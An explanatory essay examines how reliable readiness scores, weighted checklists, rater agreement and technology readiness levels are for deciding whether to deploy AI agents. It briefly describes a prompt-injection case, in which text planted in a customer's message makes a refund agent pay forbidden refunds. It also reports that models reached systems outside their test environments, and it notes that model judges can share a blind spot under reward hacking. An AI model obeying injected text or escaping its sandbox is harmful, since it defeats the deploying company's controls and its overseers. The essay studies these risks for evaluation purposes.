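# How reliable are readiness scores and weighted checklists for deciding whether to deploy an AI agent?

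## What a readiness score is and what it must do to work as a gate

A readiness score is a number or level that shows how fit an AI agent is for a particular use. Reviewers rate the agent on a list of criteria, such as task success, security and human oversight, then combine the ratings and compare the result with a pass mark. If the agent reaches the mark, the organisation deploys it. Engineers grading new technologies, doctors estimating a patient's risk and public bodies choosing between bids have long used similar methods, and much of the evidence on how well such scores work comes from their experience.

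### Agents and gates

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop to act on systems or on people's behalf. It takes in a request, produces a next step, carries it out through a tool (a database query, an email, a payment) and uses the result to produce another step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes loops that run for dozens or hundreds of steps, and gives the example of a bank that hands its loan approvals to an agent. A mistake at the first step can spread through all the later ones and show only at the end. A language model's output is also partly random, so an unchanged agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

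Agents differ from chatbots mainly in the consequences of their errors. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, points out that staff can correct or discard a chatbot's text, whereas an agent's action can alter records, expose data or trigger a payment. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) adds that, besides giving wrong answers, an agent can use the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction or act outside its approved scope.

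A deployment gate is the point at which an organisation decides whether to release an agent, release it with limits, or hold it back. Releasing with limits matters in practice because a company can let an agent prepare payments for a clerk to approve long before it lets the agent send them.

### The forms the instrument takes

The simplest instrument is a yes/no checklist. Prefactor's *Agent Deployment Readiness Assessment* has 15 questions in five categories, including whether a named person or team is responsible for the agent, whether testers have attacked it with hostile inputs, whether it has only the permissions its task requires, and whether operations staff can reach a kill switch. Solace's *Production Readiness Checklist*, which the company describes as "the gate" before live traffic, is longer and more technical. Its items include checks that no configuration file contains a password,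 that audit logging is on, and that someone has restored a backup at least once. An experienced operator then reviews the list, and every unticked box needs either a reason why it does not apply or an owner and a date for the fix.

Both companies sell agent software, and their pages are useful only as examples. They show how much checklist items can differ. Anyone with access can confirm that logging is on, but deciding whether permissions are as narrow as they could be takes judgement. A "yes" to hostile testing may mean an afternoon's work or a month's.

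A rubric partly solves that problem by describing in writing what earns each rating. Sure sets out 12 dimensions, including tool safety, human oversight and behaviour on failure, and rates each from 0 to 4. At 0 the behaviour is absent or unmanaged, at 1 it depends on manual work, at 2 the organisation has documented it, at 3 software enforces it while the agent runs, and at 4 the organisation also monitors it and can replay the evidence. Sure expects a 3 or 4 on the high-risk dimensions before an agent goes live. An agent that can initiate refunds should also need more evidence than one that summarises public help pages, because the stakes are higher.

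A weighted checklist turns the separate ratings into one number by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, uses the plain form of the calculation,

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ,

where each m is a measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, each w is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. The measurements cover success at the task, compliance with policy, faithfulness to source documents, quality of retrieval, cost and response time. Maiorano publishes three sets of weights for three kinds of user. The set for cautious users gives policy compliance 0.25 and response time 0.15; the set for users who have promised their customers speed gives them 0.15 and 0.30. The same system with the same measurements can therefore get two different scores, and neither is a mistake. When a measurement is missing, the formula leaves it out and rescales the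 other weights, and the accompanying report lists the gap.

Staged scales assign a level instead of a total. The best-known is the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale that originated at NASA and runs from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in operation. Sure proposes a shorter scale for agents, separate from the 0-to-4 ratings. Its lowest level is an experimental agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and its highest is an agent that carries out approved workflows by itself under continuous monitoring.

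The last form, the hard block, is a condition that stops deployment whatever the total score. In Maiorano's system, a run that breaks policy, for instance by asking a user for a password, cannot pass however well it does on everything else. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind a published readiness index, attaches a longer list of blocks to that index, including prohibited uses, breaches in the use of tools and missing compliance evidence, on the grounds that an average can hide a defect nobody should accept. Browne and Bailey (2025) are less strict in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a proposal for American military AI. They say a low score on a criterion such as alignment should sometimes stop a system, but commanders with an urgent need may field one that only partly meets a criterion, provided they know of the shortfall.

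### A refund agent that passes

Suppose an online retailer has built an agent that answers complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. Reviewers rate it from 0 to 100 on five criteria. The retailer has fixed the weights in advance, set the pass mark at 75 and adopted no hard blocks.

| Criterion | Rating | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 0.30 | 27.0 |
| Security | 40 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
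| Human oversight | 85 | 0.20 | 17.0 |
| Monitoring | 90 | 0.15 | 13.5 |
| Documentation | 95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 77.0 |

The total is 77, so the agent passes. Suppose also that security got 40 because testers found they could plant text in a customer's message and sometimes make the agent pay a refund that company policy forbids. The agent loses 15 of the 25 points available for security, but its other ratings are high enough that it still passes. The retailer might have good grounds to go ahead, say with a low ceiling on each refund, or to wait, but the total of 77 does not help it decide which to do.

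### Why organisations want a score, and why now

Much of the appeal of a fixed list with fixed weights is that reviewers at least ask the same questions about every agent. Bousetouane argues that too many releases rest on demonstrations and signs of general capability, and that whoever must decide has nothing that combines the technical teams' test results with the governance teams' control lists. Writing acceptance criteria down also lets other people inspect them, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent meets them. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs and that teams decide this project by project, so their recommendation of written criteria as an "objective basis" for judging readiness is too strong.

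The arguments from accountability and record-keeping are stronger. Browne and Bailey value their framework partly because it makes programme managers document how they dealt with problems they might otherwise have overlooked, such as biased data. Leaders who want a system nobody can explain have to knowingly waive the explainability requirement. Maiorano keeps the scoring formula simple so that others can audit it and product owners can adjust it. An organisation would get these benefits even from a score that predicted nothing, since after an accident it could still establish who approved the agent and what they knew. But a well-documented decision can still be a bad one, and Browne and Bailey concede that formal processes can become box-checking.

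The question has become more pressing since 29 September 2026, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models, the most capable ones: internal controls on what the models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should, among other things, keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had previously disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

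The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

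These commitments bind only the developers of frontier models, and only morally. They don't cover a retailer that uses a refund agent, and the reported terms don't prescribe a scoring method. But a minimum standard has to separate adequate from inadequate, and an auditor needs criteria to judge whether a control works. Ratings and pass marks are an obvious way to provide both the dividing line and the criteria, so it matters how far they can be trusted.

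### What the score has to do

The reliability of a rating is the extent to which repeated ratings of the same agent agree. Its predictive validity is how well a score given before deployment forecasts what happens afterwards. If two reviewers separately examine the refund agent's documentation and both give it 95, the rating looks reliable, yet it may not predict how many wrong refunds the agent will pay. Predictive validity does depend on reliability, because when ratings vary widely with the reviewer, much of the total is noise, which can't forecast anything. *AgentStripes* (2026), an eight-level maturity model for agents, reports that its levels were reproducible when the judges saw the same evidence, but that their validity is untested.

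The other distinction is between a measured quantity and an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without fixing the distances between them. On Sure's rubric a 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps need not be equal. An agent with a 4 on six dimensions and a 0 on the other six would average 2, the rating for behaviour that the organisation has documented but does not consistently automate, and that description would fit none of the twelve. Sure avoids this problem by asking for a minimum on each high-risk dimension. Response time is a measured quantity, so four seconds is twice two seconds, and the gap between two and three seconds equals the gap between three and four. The refund agent's total adds the two kinds together. Its 90 for task success could be a count of test requests handled correctly out of 100, but its 95 for documentation has no unit.

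An organisation that uses a total score to decide whether to deploy an agent relies on five premises. It needs all five, because any one can be false while the other four are true.

1. Raters agree. Different reviewers with the same evidence, or one reviewer on two occasions, must come close enough for the decision to stay the same. The refund agent clears the mark by two points. A reviewer who gave its security 30 instead of 40 would take off 2.5 and close the gate.

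2. The total keeps what matters. Adding up ratings discards the pattern behind them, and the premise is that nothing decisive goes with it. An agent with 77 on every criterion and the refund agent with its 40 for security get the same total and therefore the same decision.

3. The total predicts failure. Agents with low totals must go on to fail more often, or more seriously, than agents with high ones. Plausible criteria cannot establish this. Somebody has to follow agents after release and check whether those that scored 77 really did pay fewer wrong refunds than those that scored 65.

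4. The pass mark reflects the costs of error. A gate can make a false pass, letting through an agent that goes on to fail seriously, or a false block, holding back one that would have worked acceptably. Raising the mark generally trades the first error for the second. The right place for it depends on what each costs the retailer, including whether it can recover money paid out by mistake, and 75 may simply have looked like a respectable number.

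5. The score stays true once people aim at it and the agent changes. A team two points short of the mark has a reason to look for the cheapest two points, and better paperwork is usually cheaper than better security. The agent itself does not stand still either. Prefactor's checklist includes a question about regression tests, which repeat earlier checks after a change, because developers replace models, rewrite prompts and modify tools after release. If the retailer switches the refund agent to a new model in March, the 77 from January belongs to a different agent.

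## Whether different raters give the same rating

Other reviewers might have given the refund agent a different score from 77. Researchers in medicine, computer security and academic publishing have measured how often raters agree. They first studied human raters and more recently model judges, which are language models that rate work against a rubric. How good the results look depends heavily on how agreement is measured.

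### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement is due to chance. Two reviewers who each passed 90% of agents at random would still agree on 82% of all the agents, on average.

Cohen's kappa takes out the part that luck would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each reviewer kept the same pass rate but handed out the passes at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 agents.

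| | B passes | B blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| A blocks | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If two raters each pass 60 of 100 agents and agree on 90, their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. By chance they would both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the agents and both block 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.52. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = 0.38 / 0.48, or about 0.79. Researchers usually call a value above 0.6 high or "substantial" and one below 0.4 poor or "fair", but these labels are only conventions. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) points out that a level of agreement that is good enough in one setting may not be in another.

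Ordinary kappa penalizes all disagreements equally, whether two raters give 3 and 4 or 0 and 4, while weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so on a 0-to-4 rubric a one-step difference gets a sixteenth of the penalty for a four-step difference. This can make agreement look much better. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge matched the experts' rating exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, yet its weighted kappa was 0.84.

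A deployment gate has to turn the rating into a yes or no, and small disagreements between raters may then count as full ones. *RECITE* (2026), a study of revisions to eligibility criteria, compared a model judge with ten human experts. On a 0-to-4 scale, the weighted kappa was 0.694, about the same as between two humans. On whether a revision was acceptable, kappa was only 0.292, with a wide margin of error. An organisation that looks only at the first figure will overestimate how consistent its gate is.

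Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and any type of scale, and it tolerates missing ratings. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the cases:

ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w),

where σ²_b is the variance between cases and σ²_w the variance among repeated ratings of the same case. It has several versions, and Geijer and colleagues warn that a value is impossible to interpret unless its authors name the version. One version requires only that raters put the cases in the same order. If one reviewer always scores ten points below another, that version is a perfect 1, but with a fixed pass mark the stricter reviewer will block agents that the other lets through. A gate needs the version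 that measures absolute agreement.

### When nearly every agent passes

Developers have usually fixed an agent's obvious faults before it reaches a gate, so most agents may pass. Suppose the two reviewers again agree on 90 of 100 agents, but now both pass 89, both block one, and each blocks five that the other passes. Each reviewer passes 94%, so chance agreement rises to 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa falls to 0.11 even though raw agreement is still 90%.

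Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and the usual answer is a coefficient devised by Kilem Gwet, known as AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories,

pₑ = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of agents that the reviewers pass. This term can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can climb towards 1. In the lopsided example it is 0.113, which makes AC1 0.89. In the balanced example AC1 is 0.81, close to the kappa of 0.79.

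Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. That advice is doubtful for a deployment gate. The two reviewers blocked 11 agents between them but agreed on only one. If the gate is meant to stop the few bad agents, the low kappa is a fair warning, because the reviewers barely agree on which agents those are. The high AC1 is also correct, but it mostly reflects their agreement about agents that nobody was worried about.

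Much the same happened in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, when the organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on whether to flag 95.6% of the papers. These counts give a kappa of 0.11 and an AC1 of 0.95.

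The choice of coefficient can also change the label given to the same ratings. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) applied both coefficients to the same diagnoses of a personality disorder. One pair of clinicians' agreement was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) but "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Geijer and colleagues consider it wrong to use kappa's labels for AC1 at all. Publishing the two-by-two table is safest, because readers can calculate either coefficient from it and see how often the reviewers agreed on a block.

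### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the refund agent scores 70 in a second review instead of 77. The two reviewers may have read a criterion differently. If the same person did both reviews, that person's standards may have shifted. The second review may have used a test log that was missing from the first. Or the agent may have done worse when testers ran it again. These causes need different remedies, since a clearer rubric won't fix an agent that fails every fifth run.

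In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this last source by running agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark whose questions call for web searches, files and calculation. Here the ICC is the share of variance due to differences in difficulty between questions, rather than differences between runs of the same question. On the hardest questions, an agent built on GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance was between runs. An agent built on GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.629 and answered 44.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 6.6% for the GPT-4o agent.

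Both models are now old, and the gain from one to the next suggests that current agents are steadier. The low ICC is also partly a result of how it is calculated. When an agent fails nearly every question, its scores differ little between easy and hard ones, which lowers the ICC much as a lopsided table lowers kappa. But the result is reason enough to distrust a task-success rating from a single run. If the refund agent handled 83 test requests correctly on a second run instead of 90, its total would drop to 74.9 and it would no longer pass the gate.

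More runs help, though it matters how testers spend them. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

σ²_b / n + σ²_w / (nT).

If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks only with more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, the standard error is 68% lower with 400 runs spread over 100 tasks than with 400 runs spread over ten.

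### Professionals scoring the same software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the security industry's standard for rating the severity of software flaws. A rater picks a value for each of eight items, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the choices into a score from 0 to 10. CVSS closely resembles a weighted checklist for agents, and it comes with written definitions, a user guide and worked examples.

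In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. The raters had used it for six and a half years on average. One item, Scope, concerns whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond it. For each of the five flaws where the study examined this item, about 60% of raters said no and 40% said yes. The agreement coefficient was between 0.04 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement.

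Results on other items were only slightly better. For a flaw that lets an attacker store malicious code on a website, 58% of raters said the attack requires action by a user. This is the answer in the official examples, because the victim has to visit the page. Many raters evidently did not know this rule, and about 30% had never read the documentation.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. The repeated flaws and their descriptions had not changed, but Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants changed the severity rating of at least one of them, meaning the band (such as low, medium or high) into which the score falls. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different band.

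The study is a hard test of agreement because Wunder and colleagues chose items that experienced users had already named as troublesome. But they left out items that depend heavily on context, such as how much confidential data a flaw exposes, because short descriptions could not give enough detail. Participants still complained about missing context 67 times when rating the impact items, compared with nine times when rating Scope. Reviewers of AI agents will often lack context too, because an agent's permissions and possible harm depend on the company that installs it.

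### Two committees, the same papers

CVSS raters worked alone, but the NeurIPS experiments tested whole committees, which decided whether to accept each paper after several reviews, written replies from authors and discussion. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Kappa for these decisions is 0.33.

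The 2021 repeat was five times as large and had almost the same result. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement, so kappa is about 0.34. The 882 papers include 118 that counted as agreements only because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27%.

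The two committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers. Both rejected most papers, but of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. They agreed even less on the rarer decision to select a paper for special presentation, choosing 29 and 25 papers with only three in common. At a deployment gate where most agents pass, blocking is the rare decision, so raters may often disagree about which agents to block.

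About half of the committee leaders who answered a follow-up survey said the disputed paper was borderline and could have gone either way. This does not explain every disagreement. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so agreement within one panel does not show that another panel would agree. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other missed. The two committees also sometimes had different evidence, because for 50 papers the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher score.

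Judging whether research is novel is more subjective than checking whether an audit log is on, so agreement on simple yes/no items should be far higher than these figures. The comparison fits broader criteria, such as whether human oversight is adequate, and these often carry the most weight.

### Model judges

Model judges are cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected 129,770 judgements from five of them for $237. Model judges can also agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, at least on some tasks. In the study of scientific laws, agreement between the judge and humans fell within the range for pairs of humans on all three measures. In 13 studies covered by the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

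As described earlier, raw percentages like these include agreement that would occur by chance. On legal tasks in *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with experts on 79% of rubric items, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.589. The agreement rate also depends on which human ratings count as correct. One judge in the health-care review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

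A model judge can agree well with people overall but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a jury of three models on chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis. The jury's overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.97, for failing to refer the person to help, to 0.34, for embellishing a delusion. Anyone who plans to use a model to rate agents should therefore compare its ratings with people's ratings on each criterion.

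Model judges' ratings also change with details that should make no difference. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six openly available models a five-point rubric and rotated the order of the five options, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, one model picked the last option 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, while another favoured the first. A third, larger model showed almost no bias. Changing the order changed which of several answers ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a judge rated several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected its ratings. An earlier study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found similar shifts after small changes to score labels and reference answers.

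Negative wording can reverse a verdict. Han and Kim tested a criterion that a reply meets only if it does *not* ask follow-up questions. One judge correctly explained that a reply failed because it asked such questions, then recorded the criterion as met. Agent checklists contain many negative items ("no password in any configuration file"), and it would be safer to phrase them so that "yes" always means the reviewer found what they were looking for.

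The same judge can also give the same summary different scores on different runs. Han and Kim ran their judges three times on the news summaries. One judge's scores differed between two runs in 25% of comparisons, while another's, with its randomness set to zero, differed in 2%.

### Why model judges make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors.

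An AI judge tends to accept errors it would have made itself, which matters when its ratings help decide whether to deploy an agent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. If a retailer builds its refund agent on one company's model and has another of that company's models rate the results, the ratings are likely to be too high.

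Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might hope. In the same study, more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different makers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss with nine judges from seven model families. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes, and at that correlation no number of extra judges could raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items out of 1,000, where independence predicts fewer than one.

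Kohli's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and people disagree on many of the items, so the exact figures may not apply to agents. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared language models with a different type of automated judge. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and their errors were largely on the same cases.

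### What the usual remedies achieve

Raters can disagree even when ratings are anchored, meaning that each level has a written description. CVSS has written definitions and worked examples, but its raters still split on Scope. Anchors do help people who look at them. Wunder and colleagues found that participants who consulted the documentation while scoring gave more correct answers, and those who did well on questions about its contents gave even more, while years of experience made no difference.

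Attending an official training course made no difference either, but this evidence is weak because only 11 of the 196 participants had taken the course for the current version and 13 the course for the previous version. The study provides stronger support for giving raters the guidance as they score than for sending them on a course months before.

Splitting vague items into smaller ones does not always make raters agree more. Han and Kim tested it with five model judges from three companies on three sets of material that humans had already rated. Breaking each criterion into parts, with no other change, slightly lowered agreement among the judges on two of the three sets. They then had a model rewrite the parts on which the judges disagreed most. On the news summaries, this raised alpha, the measure of agreement, from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting other parts chosen at random had almost no effect,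 so the judges' disagreement had correctly identified which parts needed rewriting.

Agreement with human experts did not improve. On the other two sets, even agreement between judges did not improve enough to meet the study's threshold. Han and Kim's explanation is that a rewriter picks one reading of an ambiguous item without knowing which one the experts meant. They suggest using disagreement to find the unclear items and human ratings to decide what those items should mean. This also seems wise when people do the rewriting.

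Averaging has the firmest mathematical basis. If a single rater's score has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of a single rater. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for differences in reviewers' overall harshness, about half the variance in a NeurIPS score reflected a view shared among reviewers and half was particular to the individual reviewer. That makes ρ about 0.50, so the average of three reviewers should have a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the average of nine should reach 0.90. The same formula can convert a published reliability for an average into one for a single rater. If a checklist's reported reliability is 0.90 for the average of nine raters, it is only 0.50 for one reviewer, and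 that is the relevant figure when one reviewer signs the form.

The 2014 committees agreed less than the formula predicts. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, but the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their estimate of 0.50, but that estimate is for single reviewers, and the averages should have correlated at closer to 0.75. The most likely reason is that the formula assumes reviewers' errors are independent, and those of reviewers on the same committee were not. Agreement barely improved after discussion in 2021, when the correlation between committees was 0.575 on the initial scores and 0.586 on the final ones.

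Averaging cannot remove an error that all the raters share. The Spearman-Brown formula treats whatever they have in common as true signal, so a shared blind spot raises the calculated reliability. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that if model judges all respond to the same misleading feature, the average shifts without any disagreement that would reveal the error. For example, five judges might all overlook text planted in a customer's message and give the refund agent 90 for security. Adding reviewers also doesn't help with the other sources of disagreement. If ten people read the log of one test run, averaging their ratings evens out their individual quirks, but the score is still based on a single run.

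Averaging, however, works well for reducing order effects in model judges, and it takes few runs. Xu and colleagues found that, for the judges that improved at all, averaging over three random orderings of the rubric gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

### Why agreement is not enough

Noise in the ratings limits how well a score can predict later outcomes. Under classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The maximum correlation is 0.71 when reliability is 0.50, and 0.50 when reliability is 0.25.

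High agreement between raters raises the limit on how accurate a score can be, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, which would lead both to make the same wrong decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers later received. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014 that they could trace, scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, and accepted papers span a narrow range of scores, which would weaken any correlation. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores did later receive more citations. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, which measuring their agreement with each other could not have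 shown.

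## What technology readiness levels have shown in practice

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are one of the oldest staged scales, so researchers have had time to compare the ratings with later outcomes. There is less evidence than one would expect for such a popular scale, and nearly all of it concerns spacecraft and weapons.

### From a NASA planning aid to a defence gate

Stanley Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version in 1974, with seven levels. Researchers and mission planners at the agency had different ideas of when a new technology was ready to fly, and the scale gave them a common language. NASA did not define the levels formally until 1989. In 1995 John Mankins, also at NASA, published the nine-level version that most organisations now use. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, reproduce NASA's definitions, which in plainer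 words are:

| Level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the key function is possible |
| 4 | Made components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Made components work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Made a prototype or model of the system work in a relevant environment |
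| 7 | Made a prototype of the system work in its real environment, such as space |
| 8 | Finished the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully on missions |

A "relevant environment" simulates the most important and most stressful conditions of real use. The level therefore shows how realistic a test the technology has passed, but not how often it fails. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, states that an assessment does not measure a project's risk or its ability to meet cost and schedule goals.

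GAO nevertheless did much to turn the scale into a test that programmes must pass before they proceed. In 1999 it reported that putting immature technologies into a product made delays and cost overruns more likely, and it recommended that the Department of Defense use TRLs. The department endorsed them for new programmes in 2001. The main test comes at Milestone B, when a programme enters full engineering development and the department commits large sums. By law, a major programme cannot pass until the official in charge certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. That corresponds to level 6, though GAO would prefer level 7.

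Assessors usually rate only the "critical technologies" in an aircraft or satellite, meaning those that are essential to performance and either new or used in a new way. A technology below the required level can still go forward with a waiver. At BP, one of the companies that Olechowski and colleagues studied, 15 people have to sign the waiver. The only other formal waiver procedure the researchers found was in the Defense Department's guidance.

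### Whether assessors agree on a level

Few people have measured agreement on TRLs. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (2025), Townes found no indication that anyone had ever established the reliability or validity of NASA's scale. A literature search can miss unpublished work, but there is strikingly little published testing for a scale with such influence over public spending.

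Townes rewrote the scale for university offices that license inventions to companies. The new version had a level 0 for bare ideas, more precise definitions, and examples for each level. Townes then prepared one- or two-page summaries of ten technologies and invited 22 people with experience of judging maturity to rate the technologies, but only five did. Four of them rated all ten and rated them again at least two weeks later. The fifth rated four technologies once.

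The raters placed one technology at levels 5, 5, 9, 3 and 2. Across all the technologies, the intraclass correlation between raters was about zero in the first round and 0.21 in the second, with a margin of error that included zero. Raters were more consistent with their own earlier ratings, with a correlation of about 0.55.

Townes published the individual ratings, so they can be checked against a hypothetical gate with a pass mark of 6. At least one rater would have passed the technology and at least one would have blocked it for all ten technologies in the first round and for seven in the second. Of the 40 ratings that people gave twice, 26 changed, and 11 of those crossed the pass mark. One rater changed their ratings of three technologies by five levels each.

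These results come from a tiny convenience sample. None of the six university licensing specialists whom Townes invited took part, and the raters had only a short introduction to the scale, which was a rewritten version of NASA's. They worked from summaries that resembled marketing material, whereas a proper assessment team reads test reports and can question the engineers. The pilot therefore can't show how much trained NASA assessors disagree. It also doesn't support Townes's conclusion that the rewriting reduced individual variation, because nobody rated the same technologies on the original scale and agreement on the new one was close to zero.

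Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, Raytheon, BP and Google, about hardware development, and their findings suggest why experienced engineers might disagree too. The definitions rely on vague terms such as "demonstration" and "validation". A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviews in which one person wanted a physical test and another thought a simulation was enough. The definitions also leave unclear what level a technology has reached when it passes some tests and fails others. Alstom, which makes power equipment, had at least three versions of the scale across its divisions.

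Assessors may also have reasons to score a technology too high. The person who knows a complex technology best is often its developer, who may want to protect a budget or avoid scrutiny. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". GAO describes similar incentives in contracting. Contractors may be too optimistic about maturity before they win a contract, and programme managers may accept unproven technology because its promised performance attracts funding. GAO therefore recommends an independent assessment team, which should reduce the bias but won't make the meaning of "validation" any clearer.

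### Whether low levels predict delay

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. They had data on 28 NASA programmes, and for each one they compared the TRL at the start with the later delay, or slippage:

slippage = (actual duration − planned duration) / planned duration.

A spacecraft's components can be at different readiness levels, so each programme's TRL was an average weighted by component cost. Dubos and colleagues then rounded it down, for example from 4.62 to 4, because they expected the least mature components to cause most of the delay.

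| TRL at the start | Average slippage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
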